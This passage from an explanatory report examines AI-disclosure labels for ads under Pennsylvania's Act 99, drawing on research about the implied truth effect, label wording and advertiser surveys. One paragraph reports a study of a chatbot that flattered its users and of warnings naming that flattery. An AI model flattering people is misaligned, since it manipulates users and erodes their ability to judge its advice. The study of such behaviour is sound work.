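If some items carry warnings, people may assume somebody has checked the rest. Psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. When they put warnings on some false news headlines, people became slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because a missing warning no longer looked like approval.

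The social media experiment found something similar with AI labels. Participants became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made, unlabelled images.

The evidence for this effect comes from news and social media posts. Shoppers may be more suspicious of ads and so less likely to read a missing label as approval. But the effect matters more in Pennsylvania than in a state with a general label rule, because Act 99 leaves most ads unlabelled, including political ones. The governor has described the law as covering any ad that uses AI, which makes it easier to draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label.

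### "Made with AI" and "may mislead"

Researchers distinguish labels about how an item was made, such as "AI-generated", from labels about whether it could mislead, such as "this video shows events that never happened". A label can cover both.

*Unspectacular Feed* reports that Wittenberg and colleagues tested two kinds of label on social media posts, one mentioning AI and the other warning about harm. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with the posts. Warnings about harm, with or without a mention of AI, were better at discouraging people from spreading misinformation.

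*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar difference in an experiment with a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain AI disclosure had no effect, possibly because users already knew they were talking to a machine. Labels that named the flattery lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by about 0.17 standard deviations, a small change, and had limited effect on whether they followed its advice. A specific warning can therefore affect people's opinion of a source more than their behavior.

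A label's wording matters too. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites earlier research which found that people took "AI generated" as a description of how an image was made, but took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that someone was trying to mislead them. By that standard, House Bill 811 would have required a warning, and the consultants' disclaimer was perhaps a warning too, because it used the word "manipulated". Act 99's "modified or generated" is milder, so the drop in approval that the consultants found may overstate the effect of Pennsylvania's label.

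Under Act 99, whether an ad needs a label depends on whether the ad misleads, but the label describes how the business made it. Four hotel ads show what shoppers could learn from the label.

| Hotel ad | Label needed, narrow reading | Label needed, broad reading | Does the pool exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real pool | No | No | Yes |
| Accurate AI picture of a real pool | No | Yes | Yes |
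| AI picture of an invented pool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photograph with an invented pool painted in by hand | No | No | No |

If every hotel obeyed the law on the narrow reading, only the AI picture of the invented pool would carry a label, and guests would be right to distrust it. The findings about unfair distrust of accurate content would then matter very little. They would matter a great deal on the broad reading, because the hotel with an accurate AI picture would also need a label and would probably lose some bookings. The hotel with the hand-painted pool has no label on either reading, so it could benefit from the implied truth effect.

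Guests would also need to know what the label means. On the narrow reading, the law requires an ad to disclose AI content only if the ad is misleading, but people can't tell this from the label. The disclosure is less useful when the label sounds milder.

Researchers in these experiments also decide at random who sees a label, whereas businesses in Pennsylvania will decide for themselves whether to add one. A hotel that knowingly uses an AI picture of a pool it doesn't have is unlikely to label it, but a cautious hotel with an accurate picture may add a label to be safe. If many businesses behave like this, labels will appear mostly on honest ads, and guests who distrust labelled ads will often distrust honest hotels. Experiments that assign labels at random can't show how common this will be.

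### What advertisers already disclose

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade association for online advertising, published a survey on AI ads in January 2026. According to The Agile Brand Guide's *IAB and Sonata*, 83% of the advertising executives surveyed said their company used AI in the creative process, up from 60% in 2024. Of those who used generative AI to make ads, 89% disclosed it at least sometimes, but fewer than half always did.

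The IAB (2026) survey covered 104 American executives, all at companies that spend at least $1 million a year on advertising. The 89% figure comes from fewer than 90 of them, none of whom is likely to run a small local business. The survey also included 505 consumers aged 16 to 43, of whom 73% said that clear disclosure would either make them more likely to buy a product or make no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in clicks in the NYU and Emory study, and actual behaviour is usually better evidence than people's predictions about it.

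A second survey from the same month produced similar figures. Advertiser Perceptions' *AI and Ad Creative* (2026) interviewed 303 people who help decide where to advertise, 190 of whom already used AI in their ads. A third of those 190 always disclosed it, 53% sometimes did and 11% never did. Disclosing only sometimes may still comply with Act 99, which requires a label on only some AI ads. Neither survey shows whether the misleading ads were the ones with labels.

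Common ways of disclosing AI use, such as a hashtag or a caption beside a picture, may not satisfy Pennsylvania's Act 99. Among advertisers who disclosed their use of AI, 58% used a caption or description, 48% put a label on screen or in the ad itself, and 46% used a hashtag.

The IAB's voluntary guidelines would not fully solve this. PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%* describes the second version, from August 2026, which cites the NYU and Emory result and the implied truth effect as reasons not to label everything. One of its criteria is whether AI could mislead sensible viewers about the "nature, origin, or authenticity" of the picture or video. Act 99 applies almost the same words to the goods instead. The difference matters for a furniture shop that generates pictures of its sofas instead of photographing them. Under the IAB guidelines, the shop should label the pictures.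 O'Neill's broad reading of Act 99 would also require a label, but the narrow reading would not if the pictures are accurate. The guidelines also let the shop use a small sparkle icon instead of text, but an icon would not be enough in Pennsylvania if the law does require a label.
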